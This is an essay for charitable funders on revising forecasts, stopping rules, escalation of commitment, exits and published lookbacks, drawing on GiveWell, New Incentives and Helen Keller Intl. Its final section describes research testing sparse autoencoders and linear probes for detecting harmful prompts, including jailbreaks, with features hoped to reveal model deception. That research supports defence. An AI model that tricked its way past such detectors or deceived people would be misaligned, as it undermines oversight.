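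This reasoning is easy to abuse. A supporter who dislikes a result of 2 can always say that something went wrong, even though that result makes a fault less likely than it was before. The charity can protect itself by writing down the 5% before the trial and auditing the data whatever the result. People rarely look for errors after a gain of 16, though by this calculation it is four times as likely to come from a faulty trial as from a sound one.

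### Why revisions should average zero

Before the trial, the charity saw a 67.7% chance that its revised estimate would be above 4, averaging 5.90 in that case, and a 32.3% chance that it would be below 4, averaging 2.75. The average weighted by those probabilities is 4.88, the same as its original estimate. This must hold for a consistent forecaster, because if the charity expected its estimate to fall to 4 on average, it would already have reason to lower it to 4 today.

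A funder can't use the rule to judge whether a single revision was reasonable, but can apply it to a portfolio. If its estimates fall on average across many programmes, the first ones were too high. For programmes like the reminders, with a pilot result of 10, a funder that took pilots at face value would see its estimates fall by about 4.3 points on average when the trial results arrived, and four such programmes would usually be enough to reveal the error. Smaller errors take many more programmes to detect. If a funder has shrunk its pilot results but its estimates are still 1 point too high, they will fall by only 0.64 points on average. Individual revisions vary by about 1.9 points in either direction, so the funder would need about 70 programmes for an 80% chance of noticing.

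The test also depends on which programmes the funder revisits. Revisiting only those in trouble will make the average revision negative even when the first estimates were sound, and revisiting only those up for renewal may make it look too good. Revisions with a common cause count as one case, as with the dispensers, whose numbers fell in three countries because of one monitoring method. A funder that never revises its estimates will have an average revision of zero, so a zero average alone does not show that the estimates were sound.

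The number of estimates that fall can be misleading too. Suppose a fund backs ten pilots, each with a 10% chance of eventually reaching a million people and a 90% chance of reaching nobody. The right estimate for each is 100,000 people. On average, nine estimates will fall to zero and one will rise to a million, which leaves the average unchanged. There is also a 35% chance that all ten pilots fail. A fund that makes such bets should expect most of its estimates to fall, and should judge their accuracy by the average revision across far more than ten grants.

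### Forecasts that drift

It is sometimes possible to guess which way a good forecaster will move next, though some people say it shouldn't be. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the possible later forecasts, but a large chance of a small fall can balance a small chance of a large rise.

This is normal for a milestone with a deadline. Say the charity gives a 50% chance that the health ministry will sign an agreement within ten months, and that the ministry is equally likely to sign in any month if it hasn't already. The chance of no signature in ten months is 0.5, so the chance of none in the first five is √0.5, or 0.71. If five months pass without one, the forecast becomes:

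1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.71 = 0.29

The forecast would have fallen from 50% to 46% after one month, 43% after two and 29% after five, although nobody had received any bad news. At the start of the ten months, there was a 71% chance that the forecast would be 29% after five months and a 29% chance that the ministry would have signed by then. The average is 0.71 × 29% + 0.29 × 100%, which is 50%.

A funder shouldn't penalize a forecaster whose estimate falls in this way. It should worry more about a grant officer who still writes 50% after five months. The expected signing date also moves. If the chance of signing is the same each month, every month without a signature pushes the expected date back by a month, even if the charity has been completely honest.

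The forecast should usually fall further, because silence also suggests that the rate was lower than the charity thought. If the original 50% forecast came from a 40% chance that the ministry would never sign and a 60% chance that it was seriously interested, the forecast after five months of silence would be 22%.

Lewis argues that drift isn't limited to deadlines. In January 2022 forecasters on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Anyone who agreed should also have expected that the next piece of news would probably favour him. Good news might move the forecast to 63% and bad news to 54%, which average 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad.

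Drift can therefore make overconfident people look better than they are. In another of Lewis's examples, the consensus correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine happen. Someone who says 99% every time will see the consensus move his way nine times out of ten and may get a reputation for seeing things early. His Brier score is 0.098, worse than the consensus's 0.090. Many people in movements backed a cause before it was popular, and a funder can't tell from that alone whether they had better judgement or were only more confident.

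Lewis would rather check calibration over many questions, for both first and revised forecasts. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still revise badly, for instance by ignoring all evidence except the latest.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that uses the whole series of revisions. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as the probability times one minus itself, which is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a consistent forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. The reason fits on one line:

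movement − reduction = (2 × old belief − 1) × (old belief − new belief)

The last bracket averages zero for a consistent forecaster, so the difference between movement and reduction does too.

Suppose a grant officer gives a programme a 70% chance of success until the day it fails, and then drops to 0. The movement is 0.7² = 0.49. The uncertainty was 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and is now zero, so the belief moved more than twice as far as the reduction in uncertainty. But one such case proves nothing. If all the news comes at the end, the officer will jump from 70% to 100% seven times out of ten, which is a movement of 0.09, and drop to 0 the other three times:

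0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The average total movement stays the same if some of the news comes earlier. Suppose a midway report will move the officer from 70% to either 90% or 50%, with equal chance. Either change is a movement of 0.04 (0.2 squared). She can then expect a further movement of 0.09 if she is at 90% or 0.25 if she is at 50%. These average 0.17, so the expected total is still 0.21.

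A late collapse is therefore a fault only if the officer ignored earlier news. The test can't detect this, because an officer who throws away the midway report has the same record as one who never received it. Augenblick and Rabin make this point themselves and add that overlooking a signal may be forgivable when it isn't glaring. To judge a collapse, the funder has to know when the evidence arrived. The PlayPump's promoters kept raising money after UNICEF's evaluators reported in 2007, so the end of the rollout in 2009 was not a surprise.

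The test also works for quantities, with the variance (the square of the standard deviation) as the measure of uncertainty. The reminder trial reduced the variance from 5.76 to 2.07, so the charity should have expected a squared revision of about 3.7. The actual revision was 1.84 points, and its square, 3.4, is close to the expected value.

Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with various faults, each making 100 series of forecasts, and recorded how often two tests flagged them. Either test would wrongly flag a faultless forecaster about 5% of the time.

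| Fault | Caught by the average revision | Caught by movement against uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate too high (60% when 50% was right) | 52% | 6% |
| Gives each piece of news a fifth too much weight | 3% | 62% |
| Gives each piece of news 15% too little weight | 8% | 63% |

With only 30 series, the average revision detects the first fault 20% of the time, and the movement test detects the other two about a quarter of the time. A funder with a dozen grants can't learn much from either test.

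They also applied their test to real forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Its 3,408 volunteers moved their probabilities about 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty they removed. Among people who made many forecasts, those who moved their probabilities too much in the first half of a year mostly did so again in the second, so overreacting seems to be a habit.

### Small and frequent revisions

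The best-known finding about how good forecasters revise comes from the same tournament. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, studied 515 forecasters who worked alone over four seasons and answered 481 questions about world events. They could change a forecast at any time until the question closed. About half, chosen at random, first took an hour of training in such things as looking up how often similar events happen. The researchers split each person's questions into two random halves and used the pattern of revisions in one half to predict accuracy in the other.

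The average forecaster made one forecast per question and revised it once, by about 20 percentage points. People who revised often and in small steps were the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.29, against 0.43 for those who made few, large revisions. (These scores are on a scale where a constant 50% gets 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, twice the value on the scale used for Open Philanthropy's forecasts.)

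The frequency and size of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. Forecasters who revised in small steps tended to have better first forecasts, which needed less correction. How often forecasters revised was unrelated to the quality of their first forecast, but those who revised more often tended to have better last forecasts. Forecasters randomly assigned to training revised in steps about 12% smaller and were more accurate. The training probably caused both effects, but this doesn't show that the smaller steps improved accuracy.

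Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling people to take small steps. When they recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got worse. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have improved it by about 0.3%. They add that many of the clues available to their forecasters were subtle, and that the findings may not carry over to fields where large shifts are more common, such as drug trials, where information arrives in a few highly informative steps. Information from a reminder trial arrives in the same way. If the charity moved only from 4.9 to 4.5 because good forecasters make small revisions, it would still consider the programme worth $4m.

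### Weak news and strong news

Forecasters may have revised their estimates too much in total, yet many would have done better with larger revisions. They may have overreacted to minor news and underreacted to important news, which would explain both results. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) found this pattern in several settings.

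In their first experiment, 500 people learned about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed them one card from it, and they estimated the chance that it came from each deck. Almost everyone adjusted their estimate in the right direction. When the decks were nearly identical, so that the card revealed very little, people reacted as if it were more than twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they reacted as if it were about two thirds as informative as it was. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can easily tell which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they guess a moderate strength.

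Basketball fans did the same when estimating a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also tended to move too much when the outcome was still far off. Bettors and options traders have money at stake, which suggests the pattern isn't only a result of artificial experiments.

Suppose somebody thinks the reminders are equally likely to add 6 points or 2. One clinic with 100 patients in each group then reports a gain of 2. With a standard error of 7 points, this is weak evidence, and the chance that the true gain is 6 should fall only to 46%. The full trial's result of 2, on its own, should lower that chance from 50% to 8%. If people misjudged this evidence as much as the participants misjudged the cards, they would treat the clinic's report as about 1.4 times as strong as it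 is and the trial as about 0.7 times as strong. After the trial, they would still put the chance at 15%, and the supporters among them could still feel that the question was open.

People also seem to choose the wrong evidence. In an experiment reported in an earlier version of Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), participants bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. A funder with the same habit would pay for a string of small pilots instead of one proper trial. The tendency to overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news is not universal, however. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which people who overlook one feature of the evidence have this tendency, but those who overlook several may not.

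### Policymakers and good news

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran an experiment with 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as cash transfers to raise school enrolment. They then saw results randomly set above or below their own estimate, with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and assigned probabilities again.

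Officials began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups gave more weight to good news than to bad. In the broader comparison the difference in weight was 0.17, where a weight of 0 means keeping the old estimate and 1 means adopting the new result. The difference fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance, when Vivalt and Coville excluded answers that implied a weight below 0 or above 1. People also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, though this was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test.

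Only 55% of the weights implied by people's answers were between 0 and 1, with clusters near the two ends, meaning that many respondents either ignored the new studies or adopted them outright. For the reminder trial, the right weight is 0.64.

Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant would estimate an effect of 4.5 points, while a consistent forecaster would estimate 4.1. That error is fairly small, but the participant would also be too certain, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. A funder that is too certain will undervalue the next trial because it expects the trial to change nothing. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found in a pre-registered experiment that people who overestimate the accuracy of their beliefs revise them less.

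Presentation makes some difference. People responded more sensibly to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Officials can also judge evidence well when they choose it themselves. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2019), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn the results of evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs after hearing the findings.

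### A revision log

A funder can guard against several of these habits by keeping a log with one row for each revision. The reminder programme's log might look like this:

| Date | Old figure | New figure | Evidence | What would change it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | 2.0 points (SD 3) | 4.9 points (SD 2.4) | Pilot: gain of 10, standard error 4, about 310 patients per group | A larger randomised trial. A result below 3.5 would take the estimate under the break-even of 4 |
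| 31 May 2027 | 50% chance that the ministry signs by 31 October | 29% | Five months without a signature, no other news | A signature, or a refusal |
| 18 June 2027 | 4.9 points (SD 2.4) | No change | A clinic manager reports fuller waiting rooms. No comparison group | The trial's result, due by 31 October |
| 29 October 2027 | 4.9 points (SD 2.4) | 3.0 points (SD 1.4) | Trial: gain of 2, standard error 1.8, 1,540 patients per group. Audit of lists and delivery records found no fault | A second trial of the same size. It would have to find at least 5.5 to bring the estimate back to 4, which has about a 14% chance |

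The funder should copy the old figure from the previous row instead of relying on memory. The evidence column should include the sample size and, if the funder received the evidence long before the revision, the date it arrived. A gap of eight months, for example, would help a reviewer spot an officer who delayed the revision after bad news.

The June row is useful even though the estimate doesn't change, because someone has to state why the manager's report shouldn't move it. Every row with no change should name the evidence the officer considered. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, perhaps because some of them hadn't reconsidered it.

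The last column is the hardest to fill in honestly. "Further evidence" is useless there because it doesn't specify a result that would change the estimate. Someone who can't name a plausible one is either far too certain or hasn't calculated how possible results would change the estimate, and both problems are easier to fix before the next result arrives.

Corrections need their own rows in the log. If the charity finds that it counted 40 patients twice in the pilot, the estimate changes although nobody has learned anything new about reminders. One such correction means little, but if most corrections in a funder's logs lower the figure, its staff are probably checking disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing ones, or making mistakes in the direction they hoped for.

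## Deciding to continue, cut or stop, and publishing the decision

On 29 October 2027 the reminder charity lowers its estimate to 3.0 points. The programme needs 4 points to cover its cost, and the trial's gain of 2 points is below the funder's stopping threshold of 3.5. The programme may still get its $4m. The officer who recommended it may sit on the committee that decides, the charity may have promised the health ministry a launch date, and somebody will say that stopping would waste the $0.2m already spent on the trial.

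### Why people stay with a failing choice

The psychologist Barry Staw reported the classic experiment on escalation of commitment in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). About 240 business students played the finance chief of a company with falling earnings. Some chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10m, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20m between the two. Students who had picked a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13m on average. In the other three groups, the division chosen first got between $8m and $10m.

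Later replications have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's story to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in Staw's study. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. A pre-registered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's finding. So the effect is probably smaller than Staw reported, or depends on the circumstances.

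Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues left this step out because it could itself affect the results. The difference matters for grants because a grant officer who has written a twenty-page recommendation is more like Staw's students in this respect.

Schultze et al. (2012) found that people responsible for a failure didn't search for information that favoured their choice any more than others did. But in two of the experiments, they judged the information they had collected as more favourable to reinvesting, which partly explained why they put in more money. A funder could therefore have a complete file of evidence and still make a biased decision if the person who made the grant also judges the evidence.

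### Who decides, and by when

The usual advice is to have someone else make the second decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested advice of this kind in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2022 study of changing the decision-maker and records its outcome as mixed.

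A new decision-maker may also take on the old one's commitment. In the experiments in *Vicarious Entrapment*, people who felt a connection to the first decision-maker tended to keep investing in that person's failing choice. In a movement, a close colleague probably feels such a connection, so a reviewer from another programme or funder is a better choice. The advocate knows the programme best and should submit a written case, but shouldn't vote. The file should leave out what the funder has already spent, because only future costs and benefits should affect whether to continue.

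The stopping rule should also bind unless somebody overrules it in a signed memo that states the expected loss and names a fact nobody knew when the funder wrote the rule. For the reminders, the memo's author would have to explain why the funder should pay $4m for a programme it now values at $3m. A second trial wouldn't be a good compromise either, because a first result of 2 is too low to justify the cost.

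Counting the exceptions shows whether a fund follows its rules. A programme like the reminders has a 32% chance of hitting its stopping rule. If a fund has ten such programmes, the chance that none hits its rule is 0.677¹⁰, or about 2%. A fund like this that has never stopped anything probably either makes poor forecasts or ignores its rules.

The funder also needs a date for the decision and a default if it misses that date. If funding continues until somebody stops it, a busy committee will let it run. If funding lapses on 12 December 2027 unless the committee renews it, delay won't keep the programme going. This default could end good programmes by accident, so the funder should warn the charity a month before the deadline.

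### Cutting instead of stopping

Funders can often drop the worst part of a programme and keep the rest. Suppose half of the patients use town clinics, which the charity can serve for $1.2m, and the other half use remote clinics, which cost $2.8m because staff have to phone patients instead of texting them. If reminders add 3.0 points everywhere, each half yields $1.5m of benefit:

| Option | Cost | Expected benefit | Net value |
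|---|---|---|---|
| All clinics | $4.0m | $3.0m | −$1.0m |
| Town clinics only | $1.2m | $1.5m | +$0.3m |
| Stop | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This doesn't break the stopping rule, which covers full scale, but it is a new proposal and needs its own forecast and stopping rule. The charity should choose the half by cost, which it can measure well. If it searched the trial data for clinics where the reminders seemed to work, it would mostly find clinics that had good results by chance.

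### How a lookback works

A funder learns whether its decisions were good by reviewing them later. GiveWell published its first two lookbacks in 2025, at least four years after recommending the grants they reviewed. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* says GiveWell chose these grants because enough time had passed, the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the grants were large or otherwise important.

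The reviewer first finds the original estimates of the cost per person, the number of people reached and the deaths averted. She then updates each number with what the funder now knows, keeping the amount of money and the period the same, and works out which changes affected the result. Finally, she asks whether the funder would make the grant again. GiveWell lets the grantee read the write-up before publication, which catches factual errors but could also soften the criticism.

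The best time to review a grant depends on when the funder expected the benefits. A program director said in GiveWell's June 2026 webinar that a review of direct delivery can follow soon after the funding ends, while a grant meant to persuade a government to take over needs longer. A colleague added that reviewers should separate surprises the funder could have foreseen from those it couldn't. GiveWell couldn't reasonably have predicted that COVID-19 would disrupt a pneumonia programme in Tanzania, but it should have allowed for the election that delayed a malaria vaccine rollout in Kenya.

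Lookbacks are weakest at estimating what would have happened anyway. In the Tanzanian programme, advisers helped the government keep a pneumonia drug in stock, and the share of clinics that had it rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government already wanted to increase the supply. GiveWell compared the drug with other medicines that the grant didn't target, whose availability rose more slowly. This is some evidence that the advisers helped, though it doesn't replace a randomised comparison.

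### Two grants that surprised GiveWell

| | New Incentives | Helen Keller Intl |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Small payments to parents in northern Nigeria who have their children vaccinated | Vitamin A supplements for young children in five Nigerian states |
| Money reviewed | $17m, for 2021 to 2023 | $5.5m spent from mid-2021 to mid-2023, out of $7.5m |
| Deaths averted, original assumptions | 4,300 | 2,200 |
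| Deaths averted, current estimate | 7,900 | 450 |
| Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, original | 11 | 24 |
| Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, current | 25 | 2 to 11, depending on the state |

New Incentives did better mainly because it enrolled each child for $18 instead of $38, so the same money reached about 910,000 children instead of 440,000. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's own savings and the fall of the Nigerian currency, but it hadn't worked out how much each contributed. This matters for the next grant because the cost per child could rise again if the currency recovers.

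The halved cost exaggerates the gain. GiveWell now thinks 76% of the children would have been vaccinated without the payments, up from 67%, so the number vaccinated because of the programme rose by only about half, from roughly 145,000 to 220,000. Some of the remaining increase in deaths averted comes from changes in GiveWell's assumptions. For example, it now assumes that vaccines prevent 0.75 deaths from other causes for every death they prevent directly, up from 0.5, and says it is highly uncertain about this. The 7,900 deaths averted are an estimate, and the effect on vaccination still comes from a trial that ended in 2020.

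GiveWell's forecasts for this programme were poor, and it counts only 8 of 21 as right. The average Brier score for all 21 is about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 GiveWell would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Several forecasts repeat the same question, though, so they aren't independent. None of them covered the cost per child, which turned out to matter most.

Helen Keller Intl delivered about 11 million supplements in two years, almost exactly as planned. GiveWell cut its estimate for two other reasons. A new national survey suggested that 14% of Nigerian children lacked vitamin A, where GiveWell had assumed 25%. That change, with smaller ones to disease rates, lowered cost-effectiveness by about 60%. GiveWell had also guessed that 5% of children would get the supplements without the charity's help, and it now thinks the figure is about 45%, which lowered cost-effectiveness by about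 40%. Together they explain nearly all of the drop:

2,200 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 530

GiveWell could hardly have known the survey's result in 2021, but it could have checked the 5% figure, a rough guess it used everywhere the charity worked. GiveWell says that in at least three of the states it missed the chance to pay for a survey before the campaigns began. Looking back, it would have funded only two of the five states.

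GiveWell still supports the programme but has since become more selective about which places it funds. It estimates that its most recent vitamin A grant to Helen Keller Intl is 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, even though it expects supplements to cut deaths by only 1 to 11% today, compared with 19% in the trials. GiveWell warns in its lookback that choosing places by noisy estimates for individual states could bring back the optimizer's curse, and it plans to check those estimates against the views of the charity and health ministries.

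### Correcting the review itself

GiveWell published its summary of the two lookbacks on 9 July 2025. Twelve days later it found an error in the New Incentives figures and posted a notice on the lookback while it investigated. It published the corrected lookback in October.

The first version had said that GiveWell's full $120m of funding for New Incentives had averted or would avert 27,000 deaths. An outsider thought this looked too optimistic, which prompted GiveWell to look again. GiveWell noticed that New Incentives had just announced its five millionth child, while GiveWell's calculation assumed six million by the end of 2026. Staff had used the costs they expected when they made the grants instead of New Incentives' actual costs, which were lower. This error was unrelated to the criticism, and correcting it raised the estimate to 45,000 deaths averted.

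GiveWell also decided that the $120m was a misleading basis for a review because it included money that New Incentives hadn't yet spent, so the comparison now covers only the first $17m. The critic suspected the number was too high, but the error had made it too low, so outside checks can be valuable even when their conclusion is wrong.

### Reviews that can raise an estimate

Reviews that can only lower an estimate bias it downward, which is a risk because funders usually think of reviews as a way to catch failures. Before the reminder trial, the charity expected the result to move its estimate of 4.88 up or down, typically by 1.92 points. If it accepted every fall and ignored every rise, its estimate would average 4.11, about 0.77 points too low. Accepting only the rises would make it too high by the same amount.

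Rejecting an intervention that would have succeeded is as serious a mistake as funding one that fails. One of the webinar's panellists recalled that New Incentives was close to GiveWell's threshold when GiveWell first considered it, and that turning it down would have been a mistake. GiveWell would probably never have discovered that mistake, because funders review only the grants they made. Each year, funders could check the results of a few proposals they rejected that found money elsewhere.

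Grantees will also be more open about their results if a review can bring them more money, because a charity that expects only cuts has a reason to delay sharing its data.

### Whether public commitment brings earlier revision

Many people who favour publishing decisions expect it to make funders change course sooner, because outsiders can compare the result with the promise and a funder that ignores its own published rule will look foolish. The New Incentives correction began with a reader who could see the number. But GiveWell chose to be open, so it may have been more willing than most funders to revise anyway.

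Experiments on accountability suggest that publishing a decision can also lead people to defend it instead of reconsidering it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, asked people for their thoughts on disputed political questions. Some knew that they would have to explain their views to somebody whose opinions they didn't know. They considered more sides of the question if they hadn't yet stated a position, but produced more arguments for their position if they had. People who knew their audience's views and hadn't yet stated their own tended to move towards them.

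Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concludes that accountability encourages self-criticism mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and which cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision. Movements often provide the opposite conditions, as when a founder announces a promising result to supporters who already want to believe it.

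PlayPumps, whose promoters kept raising money after critical reports, fits this pattern. But one case can't show that the public pledge caused the delay, and the laboratory evidence concerns opinions formed in minutes. The related advice to judge people on how they decide, not on the outcome, also has weak support. Simonson and Staw (1992) reported that judging people this way reduced escalation, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a close 2021 replication that failed in its first experiment.

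The evidence gives funders reason to publish their uncertainty and their rules instead of a conclusion. Here are three things that the reminder charity's funder could have published before the trial:

| Published statement | What the funder has to do when the estimate falls to 3.0 |
|---|---|
| "Reminders raise attendance by 10 points." | Admit that the claim was wrong |
| "We expect 4.9 points, with an 80% chance that the true gain is between 1.8 and 8.0." | Report a figure inside its own range |
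| "We won't pay for full scale if the trial finds less than 3.5 points. We put the chance of that at 32%." | Do what it said it would |

Somebody who has published the third statement can defend her earlier position by stopping. The urge to defend a position, which makes people persist, then encourages her to follow the rule. Publishing reasons also helps, because readers can see which one has failed. If the funder wrote that it trusted the pilot because clinic managers kept good records, and the records turn out to be bad, it has a reason to revise its view without giving up the whole case at once.

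A published threshold gives the charity a target, which is another reason to have outsiders collect the data. The funder should also publish the outcome alongside the original promise. GiveWell's *Allocation of Funds Donated to the Top Charities Fund in Q1 2021*, the page that announced the Helen Keller Intl grant, now includes the lookback's result.

### Leaving without doing harm

Helen Keller Intl began working in the Nigerian state of Akwa Ibom in late 2021 and in Ekiti in May 2022. GiveWell had made the grant using a single cost-effectiveness estimate for the whole country, 24 times its benchmark. In 2022, its first state-level estimates put Akwa Ibom at about 5 times the benchmark and Ekiti at about 6, both below its threshold. By 27 May 2022, Helen Keller Intl had confirmed that it would leave both states after that year's second round of supplements.

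According to GiveWell's lookback, the state governments were unhappy. Helen Keller Intl told GiveWell that coverage fell from over 80% to about 60% after it left, and attributed the fall to the lack of a plan for the governments to take over. GiveWell hasn't verified the figures, which come from official records. It also doubts that a plan would have been enough, because health workers in both states had said before the charity came that lack of money was the main obstacle. GiveWell's latest estimates for Akwa Ibom and Ekiti, about 3 and 2, still support the decision to leave.

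The mistake was to enter before making the estimates that led to the exit. GiveWell now makes them first. It also plans to give more weight to factors outside its model when a place falls just below the threshold, because the estimates can change a lot in two years. That is reasonable, but it makes it easy for people who want to stay to justify staying. A funder could instead fix two thresholds in advance, for example entering only above 10 and leaving only below 6. It would then stay in a place whose estimate fell from 11 to 8, but leave if the estimate fell to 3.

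Helen Keller Intl says governments need at least two years' notice before it leaves, and it now intends to encourage them to plan for its departure from the start. Evidence Action has allowed about two years to close its chlorine dispensers in Malawi. Some funders budget for exits. GiveWell's *Helen Keller International — Vitamin A Supplementation* describes a 2024 grant of about $5.8m, of which $3.3m was possible exit funding for several countries.

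A long exit uses money that would do more good elsewhere. If a programme is 3 times as cost-effective as the benchmark and the funder's alternative is 8 times as cost-effective, each extra dollar spent on the programme does five eighths less good than it could. The funder should pay for a second year if it will get supplies into the government's budget or train the people who will take over. If the government has no money for the programme and no prospect of any, a second year mostly postpones the drop in coverage. The funder should still give families and health workers enough notice to find alternatives.

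The reminder charity has less to hand over. It can tell clinics before the trial begins that the messages may end, leave them the software and instructions, and warn patients before the last message so that nobody relies on a reminder that won't come.

### The price of honesty

Stopping a programme can damage a charity's reputation even when stopping is the right decision. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated people deciding whether to continue with something they had already invested in. Participants rated people who invested more as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. When there was no earlier investment, the ratings reversed. If donors judge charities in the same way, a director who stops a failing programme will look worse than one who continues it.

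Honesty about poor results sometimes benefits an organisation. After Evidence Action published No Lean Season's disappointing results, Vox called its openness a model for other nonprofits, and Evidence Action posted the compliment on its own website. GiveWell raised more money in 2025, the year of its first lookbacks, than in any previous year, though the lookbacks may have had nothing to do with it. Neither case is typical, because both organisations appeal to donors who care about evidence, and Evidence Action had large programmes to fall back on. Its chief executive told Apolitical, a website for public servants, that it closed No Lean Season partly because its staff could do more good on those programmes. A charity with only one programme would have to close altogether if it made the same decision.

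Funders can reduce the penalty by adjusting pilot results for their uncertainty before comparing charities. Suppose a rival advertises a gain of 4 points from a pilot as small as the reminder charity's. A donor who compares the published numbers will prefer the rival to the reminder charity, which reports 3.0. With the same prior and standard error, the rival's figure shrinks to 2 + 0.36 × 2 = 2.7, so the charity that tested its programme has the higher estimate. Funders can also ask every applicant what has gone wrong. GiveWell's chief executive says he distrusts reports of no problems, which gives charities a reason to admit to some.

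A funder can also cover a charity's costs when a programme stops. It avoids an expected loss of $1m by not running the reminders at full scale. It could give the charity $0.3m to close the programme properly and pilot another idea, and still be $0.7m better off. It should promise this money before the trial, so that the staff's future salaries don't depend on a good result.

New Incentives once received a grant of this kind. It paid women to give birth in health facilities before it paid for vaccinations. Longterm Wiki's *New Incentives — Exit Grant and Immunizations Pilot* reproduces the record of a $368,587 grant, with $205,024 to help close the first programme and $163,563 for a pilot of payments for vaccinations. The pilot led to the programme that GiveWell now thinks has averted thousands of deaths. Most second ideas won't do as well, but a charity can't try one if it has spent the last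 of its money defending its first.

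## Research programmes and advocacy, where a field trial is rarely possible

The reminder charity can test its idea because thousands of patients have appointments and the results arrive within months. A campaign for a new law usually has one government to persuade. If campaigning raised the chance that a country passes the law from 10% to 20%, a randomised trial would need about 200 countries in each group to detect this reliably, and the world has only about 200 in total. Research has a similar problem, because its main benefit may come once, many years later, or not at all.

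Some of the earlier practices still work. A funder can forecast the intermediate results a successful project should produce, compare a new method with the simplest one that does the same job, pay in stages, and set dates to reassess the case for the project. The funder will usually still be less certain than it would be after a trial.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as the sum of a few entries from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will match an idea that a person can name, such as legal terminology, and that the features will one day help show whether a model is deceiving people.

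Nobody knows a model's true concepts, so researchers can't check the dictionary against them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a lot of work into the method, tested it on a practical task instead. They reasoned that a method that will eventually solve hard problems should already do something useful that other methods can't easily do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported the result in 2025.

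The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training. They expected the features to do better than the probe on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn quirks of the training data.

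The probe scored 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A score of 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that its dictionaries captured too little about conversations and trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

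The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. Fixing such flaws helped the probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of the features.

The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't call them useless. It said it might return to them if it saw an especially important and tractable line of research, or significant progress on the method's main faults.

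### Other comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes when data were scarce, one class had few examples, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve on the simple methods alone. Two of the paper's five authors also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two results are not fully independent.

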